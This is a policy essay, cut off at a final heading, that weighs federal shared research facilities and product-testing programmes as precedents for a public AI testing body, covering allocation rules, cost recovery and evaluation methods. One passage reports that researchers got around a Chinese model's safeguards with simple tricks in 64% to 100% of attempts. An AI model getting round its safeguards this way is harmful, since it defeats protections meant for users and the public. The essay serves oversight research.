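# Shared Federal Research Facilities as a Precedent for Public AI Testing

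## What the shared facilities were and why they are compared with AI testing

A shared facility is a costly scientific instrument or computer that government pays for and many outside researchers use. The United States has run such facilities since the late 1940s, starting with nuclear reactors and particle accelerators and later adding supercomputers, the fastest scientific computers of their day. Starting in 1985, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, set up five supercomputer centres at universities. These centres and their successors have served researchers for four decades.

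Some advocates of public AI testing cite the government's record of sustaining shared machines. They are concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies (the developers) train and control. A public testing body would be a publicly funded organisation that tests models it did not build. Whether the record shows that government can sustain independent tests of frontier models depends largely on what problem the shared machines solved, and for whom.

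### The shortage behind the NSF centres

American universities fell behind in scientific computing during the 1970s. NSF ended its programme supporting university computing facilities in 1972. At about the same time, IBM stopped giving universities generous discounts, under pressure from the Justice Department and competitors. No American campus installed the CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early seventies, though researchers at several foreign universities could use one. This history comes from the *Report of the Panel on Large-Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982), which fifteen scientists and engineers wrote under the mathematician Peter Lax. NSF and the Defense Department sponsored it.

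Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, contributed a paper on the effects of the shortage. By mid-1982 the world had about fifty supercomputers. Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, had four Cray-1 machines each, while only three American universities had any supercomputer, and those machines were new. Astrophysicists who needed a fast machine went to the weapons laboratories, and many ended up working there. Others went to the Max Planck Institute near Munich, whose Cray-1 served physics and astrophysics. Even weapons-laboratory staff could often get more time for astrophysics in Munich than at their own laboratories.

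Visits lasted from a few days to a few months. Visitors might work 100 hours a week, and often could not look at their output until they had left. Smarr quoted "Teller's Rule" (after the physicist Edward Teller) that the hardest problems in science need at least 100 hours on the fastest computer available. He thought there was virtually nowhere in the world where an off-site visitor could get that much Cray time in a year.

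Researchers couldn't afford to buy enough time either. Smarr told the Los Angeles Times, in *Scientists to Receive $200 Million for Four Centers*, that commercial time cost up to $2,000 an hour, while a generous federal grant for computing might come to $10,000 a year. At that rate, the grant would buy five hours, and Teller's hundred hours would have cost $200,000. Researchers who couldn't pay had to beg for time, and success "was dependent on whom you knew".

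Smarr was campaigning for a machine at Illinois and admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal. Kenneth Wilson, a Nobel laureate in physics and an ally in the campaign, conceded in the same volume that no committee he had served on had managed to document how important theorists' computing needs were, and that many eminent scientists were sceptical of large-scale computing. The country was short of machines, but researchers also lacked access to some it already had. The panel noticed that supercomputers at the University of Minnesota and Colorado State University had time to spare while leading scientists elsewhere were clamouring for access. Academics also hardly used the capacity available from commercial services, apparently because they lacked the money and the fast network connections.

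The panel's best evidence was a comparison between fields. Fusion energy, atmospheric science and aerodynamics had national computing facilities, and their researchers had some access, if not enough. Fields that tried to pay for computing out of individual research grants had almost none. In a grant, the panel reasoned, the cost of a machine competes with the salaries of the scientists, and the machine loses. Lax and colleagues therefore recommended a national programme with four parts:

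- access, over fast networks, to supercomputers that government would keep up to date
- research on software and algorithms
- training
- development of new machines beyond what the market would produce

They saw three ways to provide access: enlarge existing centres, put machines in more government laboratories and open those to outsiders, or set up regional centres at universities. They left the choice to the agencies.

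NSF took the third route. In a follow-up study, two of its officials, Marcel Bardon and Kent Curtis, proposed up to ten centres within three years and a network to connect them, according to *Supercomputers* (1986), an Office of Technology Assessment background paper for Congress. Smarr and Wilson spent much of 1984 lobbying Congress. NSF asked for $20 million to start a single centre; Congress gave it $40 million, and in 1985 NSF announced four centres at a cost of $200 million over five years. Scientific need alone had not moved Congress in the previous decade, and Wilson credited the fear of competition from Japan, which had begun to build supercomputers as good as American ones.

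### The programmes in order

The fusion researchers' facility that the panel presented as a model is now the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC). NERSC's *Our Roots* describes its history. *Did you know* (2017), from Grainger College of Engineering, lists the five original NSF centres, and NCSA, which Smarr founded at Illinois, has published an account of the NSF programmes up to 2021.

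| From | Programme | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–47 | National laboratories | Government makes wartime atomic research permanent, mostly under contractors; nine universities found Brookhaven to share reactors and accelerators |
| 1974 | Fusion computing centre, now NERSC | A supercomputer at Livermore serves fusion researchers at several sites; other sciences get 5% of its time in 1983 |
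| 1985–86 | Five NSF centres | Princeton, San Diego, Illinois and Cornell, then Pittsburgh |
| 1997 | PACI (Partnerships for Advanced Computational Infrastructure) | NSF funds alliances of many institutions around leading centres |
| 2001 | TeraGrid | NSF links machines at separate sites into one system |
| 2011 | XSEDE | One organisation coordinates the sharing of machines across the country |
| 2022 | ACCESS | Several teams take over XSEDE's work |
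| 2024 | NAIRR (National AI Research Resource) | NSF starts a pilot that gives researchers computing, data and models for AI work |

NERSC is the longest-running computing programme in the table. It began with a second-hand machine, and its only purpose was to give fusion researchers computing power like that of the weapons programmes. It moved from Livermore to Berkeley in 1996 and had almost 10,000 users by 2024. NSF programmes have given researchers continuous access to shared machines since the mid-1980s, but the organisations providing them have changed every several years. NERSC and the national laboratories are therefore better evidence than the NSF programmes that government can keep a single organisation going for decades.

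### What a test of a frontier model involves

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In the simplest kind, which is automated, staff give the model a set of tasks, and software or another AI model grades the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has published step-by-step guidance for this kind of test. The network's ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union.

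Suppose a testing body wants to know whether a new model could help people break into computer systems. That question is too broad to test directly, so the staff test whether the model can write an input that exploits the one hidden flaw in a small program. They write 200 such programs and keep them private, because a model trained on them might reproduce the answers from its training data. They give the same programs to human security specialists for comparison. Then they set the protocol, meaning the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets and what counts as success.

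In the first run the model solves 60 of the 200. The staff read the failures and find that the model refused many tasks and misunderstood others. They rewrite the instructions, and it solves 110. Testers call this step capability elicitation. It matters because a body that stopped at 60 would have told the government that the model was about half as capable as it is. But staff can tune the instructions so closely to these 200 programs that the score becomes a poor guide to how the model performs on others. The network's guidance therefore asks testers to record every change and its effect, and to check automatic grades against human judgement on a sample.

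A score of 110 still does not settle the original question, because real systems are larger and messier than test programs, and a criminal with the model may do no better than one with a search engine. To find out whether the model helps, testers run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. The US government published draft guidance on such studies only in November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI).

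Safeguards need another kind of test. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple tricks to get around a Chinese model's safeguards and succeeded 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, and that is one reason to want a public body that can run the same test.

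An evaluation, then, needs:

- the model, in a version close to the one that customers will get
- computing, enough to run every task several times
- test material that the developer has not seen (a separate government programme now tests models on hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*)
- skilled staff, who can write hard tasks and can tell a refusal from an inability
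- time, preferably before the model goes on sale
- freedom to report the result, including one that the developer or the government would rather not see

A supercomputer centre also needs computing, staff and time, but it can buy its main machine from a manufacturer. In the 1970s computers came without software, according to NERSC, so the fusion centre had to write the system that let remote users work on its Cray-1. Other centres, including some of NSF's, later adopted that system. A testing body starts with less, because methods for testing AI are still being developed and it has to work on them while using them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, says in its introduction that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

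### The existing American testing body

The United States already has a small public testing body. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its original purpose was to define AI's risks and offer guidance on reducing them, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

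In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned it to make voluntary agreements with developers, assess foreign models, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has nearly the same wording as the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI, the name used here, has $10 million a year, and Congress began asking in August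 2026 why it had stopped publishing certain safety reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The case for the comparison

Outside AI testers in 2026 are in a similar position to Smarr in 1982. What they need is held by a few organisations that built it for other purposes. They need permission to use it, often get only a short time, and have to rush their work. No single research grant would cover what they need. Government solved that problem once by paying centrally for the expensive part and letting many people use it. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment warned that relatively few experts were available to run the seven new federal and university centres about to open, but the centres opened anyway.

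A second argument, from economics, is that evaluation infrastructure is a public good. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and its producer cannot easily charge everyone who benefits. Trustworthy test results fit this definition because, once they are published, customers, insurers, regulators and rival companies all benefit, and most pay nothing.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the argument into a model. They write a system's score on a test as

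s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the system's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias (from leaked test questions, for instance), ε is random noise and B is the validity of the test. As B falls, the noise grows; halve B and the variance of the noise term quadruples. And B does fall, because a task separates strong models from weaker ones only while its difficulty is close to what the best models can do. Once every leading model solves it, it carries no information. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models passed the human score within eighteen months of its introduction. Somebody has to keep writing harder tasks, and in the model each step up in difficulty costs more than the last.

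Society as a whole should spend on a test's validity until the last dollar brings a dollar's worth of benefit. A private producer stops sooner because it receives only a share of the benefit. As an invented example, suppose that spending I million dollars on a test brings society benefits worth 20√I million dollars. The best amount to spend is then $100 million. A company that captures 30% of the benefits maximises 6√I − I, so it spends $9 million.

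The Lax panel had similarly argued that manufacturers maximising short-term returns would invest less in building new supercomputers than the national interest required. For *access* to supercomputers, the panel relied instead on its argument about grants and salaries. An hour on a Cray is not a public good in the economist's sense, because when one researcher uses it, nobody else can. The public-good argument is therefore stronger for AI tests than it was for machine time.

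The argument proves less than its supporters may want. The result follows from the assumption that α is below one, and its practical importance depends on how far below. Developers already have reasons to test, because customers pay for reliability. Esposito and Zhang support their claim that good test-writers are scarce with data on about a thousand professionals from one company's platform, micro1, which may not represent the wider market. Even if public money is justified, a public body may not be needed, since government could also pay private or university testers. Esposito and Zhang recommend "public or quasi-public investment" under independent governance, with open procedures and secret test questions. The secrecy departs from the supercomputer precedent, because a shared computer is meant to be widely used, whereas a test question loses value as more people see it.

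### Lending an instrument and judging a product

The largest difference is who wants the work done. A supercomputer centre provides a machine to people who asked to use it. Smarr wanted time on a Cray, the manufacturer wanted to sell one, and the university was glad to house it. A failed calculation mattered little to anyone except the person who ran it. A testing body, by contrast, judges someone else's product, and a bad result may reduce the owner's sales or lead to new rules. Yet the owner usually decides whether the tester gets access to the model before release, because CAISI's agreements are voluntary.

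This also affects who lobbies for a facility. Sixty-five colleagues, from accounting professors to biologists, helped Smarr with his proposal for a centre at Illinois, and they knew what they stood to gain. Most people who benefit from an honest AI test do not know it, because the benefit is that no harm came to them. If few will pay for testing, as the public-good argument holds, then few will lobby for it either. AI companies may be an exception. ABC News reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But a company can sincerely want a testing body to exist and still resent its findings.

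AI testing is more like the work of the shared facilities when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone with enough computing power can download and run its trained parameters. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the model that Fasano and colleagues tested, and made its weights public. On 17 September CAISI published its own assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Because the weights were public, CAISI needed machines, staff and test material, much as a supercomputer centre would, but not Z.ai's consent. The most capable models are closed, however, and a public body that wants to test one before release must first ask the developer.

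## Setting rules for who may use a public facility

Before the NSF centres opened, an astrophysicist who needed a Cray supercomputer had to know somebody who had one. At the centres, researchers instead apply for a set amount of machine time, experts review the application, and the facility awards all, part or none of the request. A public testing body with its own computers would need similar rules if it wanted to let outside researchers use them, for instance to test open-weight models.

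### One project from application to final report

ACCESS, the NSF programme that now shares out time on research computers across the country, has four tiers. The credit limits below come from ACCESS's *Use credits*, and the rest comes from its published allocation policies.

| Tier | Limit in credits | What the applicant writes | When the decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | An abstract | Usually within two weeks |
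| Discover | 1.5 million | One page | Usually within two weeks |
| Accelerate | 3 million | Three to five pages | Usually within two weeks |
| Maximize | None; awards are in machine time | A full proposal | Twice a year, after a panel meets |

One credit is worth about an hour on a single processor core, or a gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. An hour on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, takes more credits.

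Suppose a computer scientist at a state university has a three-year NSF grant to study whether open-weight models keep their safeguards when users retrain them. She estimates that her runs will use 2.4 million credits, which puts her in the Accelerate tier under the actual rules.

Researchers at American institutions are eligible for ACCESS if they are at least graduate students, whatever their field or source of funding. Company researchers can also apply if they are prepared to publish, but ACCESS does not support confidential work. Retired and self-employed researchers lost their eligibility after NSF issued new research-security guidance in July 2025, and everyone on a project now needs an email address from their institution.

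Members of a volunteer expert committee read her proposal. They check whether her methods suit the question, whether the planned runs are necessary and sufficient to answer it, and whether she has chosen suitable machines. NSF judged the science when it awarded her grant, so they don't judge it again, though they would have to if she had no peer-reviewed grant. They can recommend the credits she asked for or a smaller Discover award.

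If they approve, she starts with 1.5 million credits, half the tier's limit. She exchanges them for hours on a particular machine, if the site that runs it agrees. To get the other 900,000 credits, she submits a progress report of no more than three pages. At the end, she files a final report, lists her publications and forfeits any unused time.

Researchers who need more than 3 million credits apply to the Maximize panel. Its members judge each request on its merits, without considering how much computing time is available. If they recommend more than the machines can supply, staff reduce the awards using a formula that cuts large ones more than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants. Applicants have four weeks to appeal.

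### Competing for the largest machines

The Energy Department's counterpart, INCITE, awards up to 60% of the time on two of the world's fastest computers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne. Awards usually run from 500,000 to 2 million node-hours a year, where a node is one of the many linked computers inside the machine. These awards are often 100 times larger than those of more widely available programmes, according to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. Researchers anywhere in the world, including those at companies, can apply.

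Applicants must do much more than they would for ACCESS. They write up to 15 pages and attach a table that assigns node-hours to each milestone. They must also provide measurements showing that their software runs well on a machine of this size. Newcomers can get a small amount of time from a laboratory director to make those measurements. International panels then rank the proposals, mainly by potential impact, while laboratory staff assess whether each team is ready to use the machine. A committee of laboratory managers makes the awards.

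Each winning team gets scientific and technical support from named staff, including someone with a background in the team's field or a related one. The team reports periodically, for example every quarter, and must reapply for each additional year, as *INCITE's Proposal Renewal Instructions* explain. The program accepts AI projects. Berkeley Lab's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program* records an award of 200,000 node-hours on Frontier to Silvia Crivelli, who is developing language models for public health surveillance.

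The application process is slow. INCITE accepted proposals for 2027 computing time from 8 April to 15 June 2026 and planned to announce the awards in November. Even a team that applied on the last day would wait more than six months to start computing.

### What allocation achieved at the NSF centres

NSF began by buying time on other organisations' computers. More than 200 projects shared a little over 5,000 hours, an average of about 25 hours each, or a quarter of the roughly 100 hours that Teller's Rule called for. Ten years later the centres were serving 7,000 to 8,000 users a year. These figures come from the report of a task force, led by Edward Hayes, that NSF convened to decide whether the centres should continue (NSF, 1995).

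Mathematics and the physical sciences accounted for 57% of research use in 1994. Cosmologists simulated the formation of galaxies, chemists studied how proteins fold, and engineers' share of use was growing. The task force credited smog simulations at two of the centres with a change to the Clean Air Act, but it had few ways to measure the value of the science. It found that reviewers had scored the NSF grant proposals of the 320 people who led the larger projects about as highly as a random sample of NSF grants. The task force admitted that this was weak evidence, because the scores were for proposals written before the research took place. The scores suggest that the centres weren't giving time to poor scientists, but they can't show that the committees picked the best projects.

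About 8% of users got about 80% of the computing, and critics complained that the centres served an elite. NSF's task force thought this concentration was right for machines meant to run the largest problems. It also found that the heaviest users kept changing. None of the 24 largest projects in early 1995 had been among the large projects of 1992. Because a new project can be led by someone who already had a large one, the task force also counted leaders. More than two thirds of the professors in the top 50 in 1995 had not been in it three years earlier.

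Other complaints were harder to answer. Researchers asked for at least twice as much computer time as the centres had, and the unmet share was growing. Some scientists objected to the "double jeopardy" of having to win a grant from NSF and then win computer time from a separate committee, whose members might not know their field. The task force did not think this was a problem yet, but it conceded that a researcher could win a grant and still be refused computer time. Small users were unhappy because their jobs shared a supercomputer with thousands of others and could finish sooner on a workstation in their own department. The centres encouraged them to switch to workstations, and the number of users fell after 1992.

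The task force also ran an online survey. Of the 513 respondents, 78% said the centres had a significant or critical influence on their research. The sample favoured the centres, since three quarters of respondents had used one in the past year and some had heard of the survey from the centres. Even so, many wrote that they couldn't get large enough allocations and that applying took too long. Many also called the centres' staff very helpful or indispensable.

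Some respondents suggested an online application and general-purpose units that they could spend on any machine. ACCESS now offers both. A more radical proposal was for NSF's scientific divisions to give out vouchers, called "green stamps", with their grants, so that the centres would have to compete for users. The task force liked the competition but was less keen on letting researchers spend the vouchers on anything, as some proposed. Students and travel would then take priority over the largest machines, much as Lax's panel had said salaries did in ordinary grants. ACCESS credits avoid this problem because researchers can use them only for computing and storage.

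The shortage has eased, at least in the top ACCESS tier. ACCESS (2024) reported that 90 projects had received on average 90% of what they requested, with capacity left over, though that average seems to leave out projects that received nothing. INCITE is more selective, but less so than many grant programmes. It chose 75 of 108 proposals in one round, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*.

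### Merit review and the choice of what to test

These rules work well for the computer scientist with the open-weight models, because she needs machines and ACCESS lends them on the basis of a proposal of a few pages. A testing body could adopt the tiers almost unchanged for outside researchers. It would also benefit from providing support staff, as INCITE does. In the example of the 200 hidden flaws, an outside team without that help might have stopped at the first score of 60.

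Review can also take weeks rather than months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after INCITE's deadline. If the calendar stays the same, a team that wanted to test the model through INCITE would apply in spring 2027 and start in January 2028, about seventeen months after the release. Through ACCESS, the same team could have had an answer in two weeks if 3 million credits were enough. Reviewers for the NAIRR pilot generally take up to a month, according to Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations*. The delay therefore affects the largest requests most. A testing body could avoid much of it by reviewing small and medium requests continuously and reserving some machine time for urgent ones. INCITE's 60% ceiling leaves room for other routes, and both laboratories accept requests for their directors' discretionary time all year.

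Speeding up the review would not settle which models get tested. A shared facility studies only the problems that applicants propose. This does little harm in astrophysics, where a galaxy can be observed next year instead, but millions of people may already be using an AI model that nobody has applied to test.

Peer reviewers also tend to reward novelty, but much of the value of testing comes from repetition. A government that wants to know whether models are getting better at breaking into computers needs the same test run the same way on each new model. The fifth run of a test would probably do badly in a competition that ranks proposals by potential impact. ACCESS reviewers might accept it, since they rely on the funder's judgment of the science, but a funder would first have to award a grant for repeating a test.

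A testing body should therefore draw up its own list of models to test, and use merit review only for the computing it lends to outsiders. The Energy Department already makes a similar split. Besides INCITE, it runs a programme called ALCC, which, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, gives annual awards to projects aligned with the department's mission. Outside projects would still be useful, because a single agency with a fixed list will miss dangers it has not thought of, and the turnover at the NSF centres suggests that open competition keeps bringing in new people.

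An AI testing body would need to change two of the ACCESS rules even for outside projects. The first bars committee members from reviewing requests from their own institution, former students or recent collaborators, so it covers only ties to the applicant. In AI testing, a reviewer may instead have ties to the company whose model the applicant wants to examine. ACCESS recruits reviewers from commercial organisations as well as universities, so a reviewer could see a confidential plan for testing their employer's product. The second rule makes the title and abstract of each award public, which could alert a developer to a planned test. The testing body could extend the conflict rule to cover ties to developers and withhold abstracts until the tests are over.

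The NSF centres once had the chance to judge products, since they bought machines from competing manufacturers, used them heavily and knew their faults. Yet NSF's task force concluded that they could not be the main source of criticism, because candid feedback would make them "harsh critics of the vendors" and put a government-funded group in the position of naming winners and losers. The task force left that job mainly to industrial customers and thought the centres should stick to informal feedback. A public testing body would have to make the product judgements that the centres avoided.

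### Free for open research, full cost for private research

The Energy Department's national laboratories also have to decide who pays and who owns the results. Many of their instruments and computers are user facilities, which outside researchers can use under published rules. Access is free for researchers who intend to publish, while those who want to keep their results private pay the full cost.

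The Department of Energy's *Pricing of Departmental Materials and Services* (2026), an internal order approved in August, contains the current version of this rule. The department has charged outsiders full cost by default since 1980. It bases the exception for open research on the Energy Policy Act of 1992. A proposed regulation, *General Policy for Pricing and Charging* (2026), explains that free access for open research advances the department's own scientific mission because nobody owns results that researchers share without charge, whereas the results of private research belong to a third party that might profit from them.

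Full cost means direct costs, overheads and a federal administrative charge, currently 1%. If a large company's experiments cost a laboratory $900,000 directly and $300,000 in overheads, the company would pay $1,212,000. An open project using the same hours would pay nothing, except perhaps for extras. An earlier version of the order, the Department of Energy's *Pricing of Departmental Materials and Services* (2018), gave unusual security arrangements as an example of an extra, and some AI tests would need them. The weapons laboratories are an exception. By law, outsiders use their capabilities on a cost-reimbursable basis, so an outside tester could not count on free time there.

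A company that pays the full cost of proprietary research keeps the technical data and the rights to new inventions, with limited exceptions, according to the Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*. Berkeley Lab staff may take part in open research but not in a proprietary user's research. INCITE also accepts proprietary projects at full cost and puts them through the same peer review as other projects.

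Nearly all user projects at the Molecular Foundry, a user facility for nanoscience at Berkeley, are open rather than proprietary. The NSF centres sold time to companies, and NSF's task force found that a small number of firms bought most of it. Sales dropped in 1991 because three firms stopped buying time, and each then bought its own high-performance machine. The task force saw this as a possible success, since the centres existed mainly for academic research and had shown industry what the machines could do.

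AI developers are already past that stage. They have their own computing, and they would come to a testing body for its staff, secret test questions and credibility. The proprietary track is a poor fit for these needs. Under Berkeley Lab's version, a developer would run its own tests on a public machine, without the laboratory's researchers, and would own the results. It could advertise good scores and withhold bad ones, which would mislead the public.

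The open track does not fit perfectly either, because free users are expected to publish, but test questions have to stay secret. The department's order counts classified research as open if researchers can publish it in classified venues. The department therefore already gives free access to some work that the public never sees, as long as the owner of the results can't keep them from everyone else. A testing body could apply the same idea more narrowly by requiring outside testers to publish their findings and methods but share the questions only with the body and other approved testers.

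Developers could still pay the full cost of testing, which would save public money, but paying need not give them ownership of the results. The contract would have to give the testing body the data and the right to publish, whatever the score. A national laboratory could not add these terms to its usual contracts, because the department does not allow changes to its two standard user agreements, according to SLAC's *User Agreement General Comments FAQ 2023* (2023), which is addressed to users of its X-ray facilities. The laboratory would need a different kind of contract that the developer was willing to sign.

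## Testing products that others made

The NSF centres avoided judging the machines they bought, but other federal bodies have tested companies' products for decades. Aircraft makers have used government wind tunnels since the 1950s. NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000 and also oversees the testing of encryption products. In July 2026 it opened a programme for AI models.

| Programme | How the tester gets the product | Who sets the test | Who pays | Who sees the results | Running since |
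|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnels | The company brings a model aircraft | The company, within a plan that NASA approves | The company, or government for its own projects | The company, plus the sponsoring agency on government projects | 1950s |
| Face recognition | The developer sends encrypted software | NIST | Government | Everyone | 2000 |
| Encryption products | The company hands it to a private laboratory | Government, through a published standard | The company | Everyone can see the certificates | 1995 |
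| AI Technology Evaluation | The developer submits a model | NIST and outside data providers | NIST provides the testbed | Everyone | July 2026 |

### Wind tunnels that industry could book

A wind tunnel blows air past a model of an aircraft while instruments measure the forces on it, so engineers can find faults in a design before anyone flies it. In 1945 American investigators in Germany found an unfinished supersonic tunnel near Munich that would have needed 100,000 horsepower, and plans for one five times as powerful. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, and the Army Air Forces each responded by planning a huge research centre.

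Aircraft companies could not or would not pay for tunnels this large, so they wanted the government to build them. But they feared that the government would then take over the development of new aircraft, which they considered their own business. *Model Research*, Alex Roland's history of the NACA, follows the dispute from the first joint plan, which would have cost more than $2 billion, to the Unitary Wind Tunnel Plan Act of 1949. The Act authorised $136 million for three supersonic tunnels at the NACA's existing laboratories, $10 million for university tunnels and $100 million to begin an air force centre.

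Industry got most of what it wanted. Under the law, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), the agency runs the tunnels with its own staff but makes them available "primarily to industry for testing experimental models". It must schedule and conduct the tests to suit industry's requirements and allocate time in the public interest, with emphasis on military needs.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Development Work for Industry in NASA Wind Tunnels* (1986) describes how companies could have their products tested in NASA's tunnels. A company wrote to the director of a NASA centre, then met the staff to explain what it wanted to measure and why it needed a NASA tunnel. NASA approved the plan, and its staff or contractors normally ran the tests. The company chose the number and order of the runs within the plan and could change them as results came in. NASA was responsible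 for the accuracy of the data, but not for the conclusions others drew from them.

Ownership of the results depended on who paid for the test. A company testing its own project paid the full cost, as proprietary users of the national laboratories do. NASA then produced a single set of final results, which became the company's property. If NASA's staff later wanted to review the results, they had to borrow a copy from the company and return it. For a government project, such as a fighter under an air force contract, NASA charged nothing and sent the data to the company and the sponsoring agency at the same time.

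In the early 1950s, manufacturers asked the NACA to charge for all tunnel work, because a paying customer could run tests its own way, without official supervision or the risk that a rival would learn its secrets. Many in the industry thought the NACA was sometimes careless with confidential information. The NACA agreed to charge only for strictly private work. If it had charged for military projects, public money would have gone from the military to the contractor, which would have kept a percentage for overhead and sent the rest back to the Treasury.

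Companies used the tunnels willingly because they could not easily build their own, and because a bad result on a private project stayed private and showed them what to fix. But they used them less often than Congress had expected. Most of their work was for the military, so they seldom needed a tunnel for civilian projects, and the NACA's researchers had plenty of time in tunnels that were nominally for industry.

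Use grew later, and NASA (1994) described the tunnels at its Ames centre in California as its most heavily used, with 60,000 operating hours. NASA still offers them to companies and advises customers to get in touch at least seven months ahead. In *An Update of the Nation's Long-Term Strategic Needs*, Anton, Raman and colleagues (2009) found that the country still relied on NASA's test facilities, but that their use varied greatly from year to year.

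If public AI testing followed the rule for private projects, a company could withhold bad results, as it can under the national laboratories' proprietary track. The rule for government projects is more useful because an agency that buys an AI model could put the same term in its contract and receive the test data at the same time as the developer.

### Face recognition tests on hidden photographs

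Face recognition software turns a photograph into a set of numbers that describe the face, then compares two such sets and produces a similarity score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software reports a match. One-to-one matching checks a traveller against the photograph in a passport. One-to-many matching searches a whole collection, as police do when they have a picture of an unknown suspect. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

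The procedure for entering a test appears in NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) and, for a test on video, in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*:

1. The developer signs an agreement. NIST does not allow anonymous entries.
2. The developer adapts its software to an interface that NIST publishes, so that NIST can run every entry in the same way.
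3. The developer runs the software through NIST's validation package, which also assembles the files to submit.
4. The developer encrypts the files and sends them. Until NIST receives them, it can withdraw without any mention in the final report.
5. NIST runs the software on its own computers, on photographs that it keeps from developers. It takes entries in order of arrival and charges nothing.
6. NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name. The developer can advertise them if it adds that NIST does not endorse the product.

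In return, NIST treats the software as confidential business information, uses it only for the agreed test and does not share it without written permission. Developers also submit it in compiled form, which computers can run but people cannot easily read. Face recognition developers therefore keep their product secret but give up control of the results, whereas aircraft companies could keep both their designs and their results secret.

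NIST used this arrangement to study whether the software made more mistakes with some groups of people than others. In the study, published in December 2019, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The photographs came from four government collections that few organisations outside government could have assembled: mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings.

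In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. With a 100-fold difference, a border gate that wrongly accepted one impostor in 10,000 from one group would accept one in 100 from another. Among algorithms developed in the United States, false positive rates were highest for American Indians. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggested that the training photographs might matter, although the study did not investigate causes. In one-to-many searches, false positives were more common for African American women. But some algorithms had only small gaps in these searches, and those with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate.

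A single accuracy score would have hidden all this. NIST already held the software and had the right to publish results, so it could study bias without asking each developer to take part.

The tests now run continuously, and in the main categories a developer can enter a new version every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025). NIST paused the tests for about a month in 2025 to update its computers, as Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reported. New companies still join, including Iris ID and the Vietnamese firm FPT Telecom, which entered the one-to-one test for the first time in an update covered by Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

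Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic gaps have persisted. Nearly seven years of published results have not been enough to remove these gaps, but they let buyers choose algorithms with smaller ones. Under the latest change, newcomers to the one-to-many test must first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching, as Singal (2026) reported in October in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. This should stop weak software from using up testing time, and an AI testing body with few staff could use a similar filter.

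### Encryption products and the queue for certificates

Government can also leave the testing to private laboratories and check their work. It does this for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle the keys. NIST and Canada's cybersecurity agency have run the programme since 1995. A company chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it to test the module against a published federal standard. The laboratory sends its report to the government, whose reviewers can ask questions before they issue a certificate. Companies accept this because federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information.

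The arrangement adds testers without adding many civil servants, but every report still has to pass through the same government office. In the early 2020s, companies often waited more than a year for a certificate. If laboratories sent in 30 reports a month and reviewers could finish only 25, 300 reports would be waiting after five years, a year's work for the reviewers. Accrediting more laboratories without hiring more reviewers would make the backlog grow faster.

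A certificate also covers only one version of the module. A company that fixes a security flaw may have a certified version with the flaw and a safer version still awaiting certification. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so after a year's wait, a certificate would cover a model that few people still use. An AI testing body that accredited private testers would need either to let them publish first and audit a sample of their reports afterwards, or to hire reviewers as fast as it added testers.

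### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

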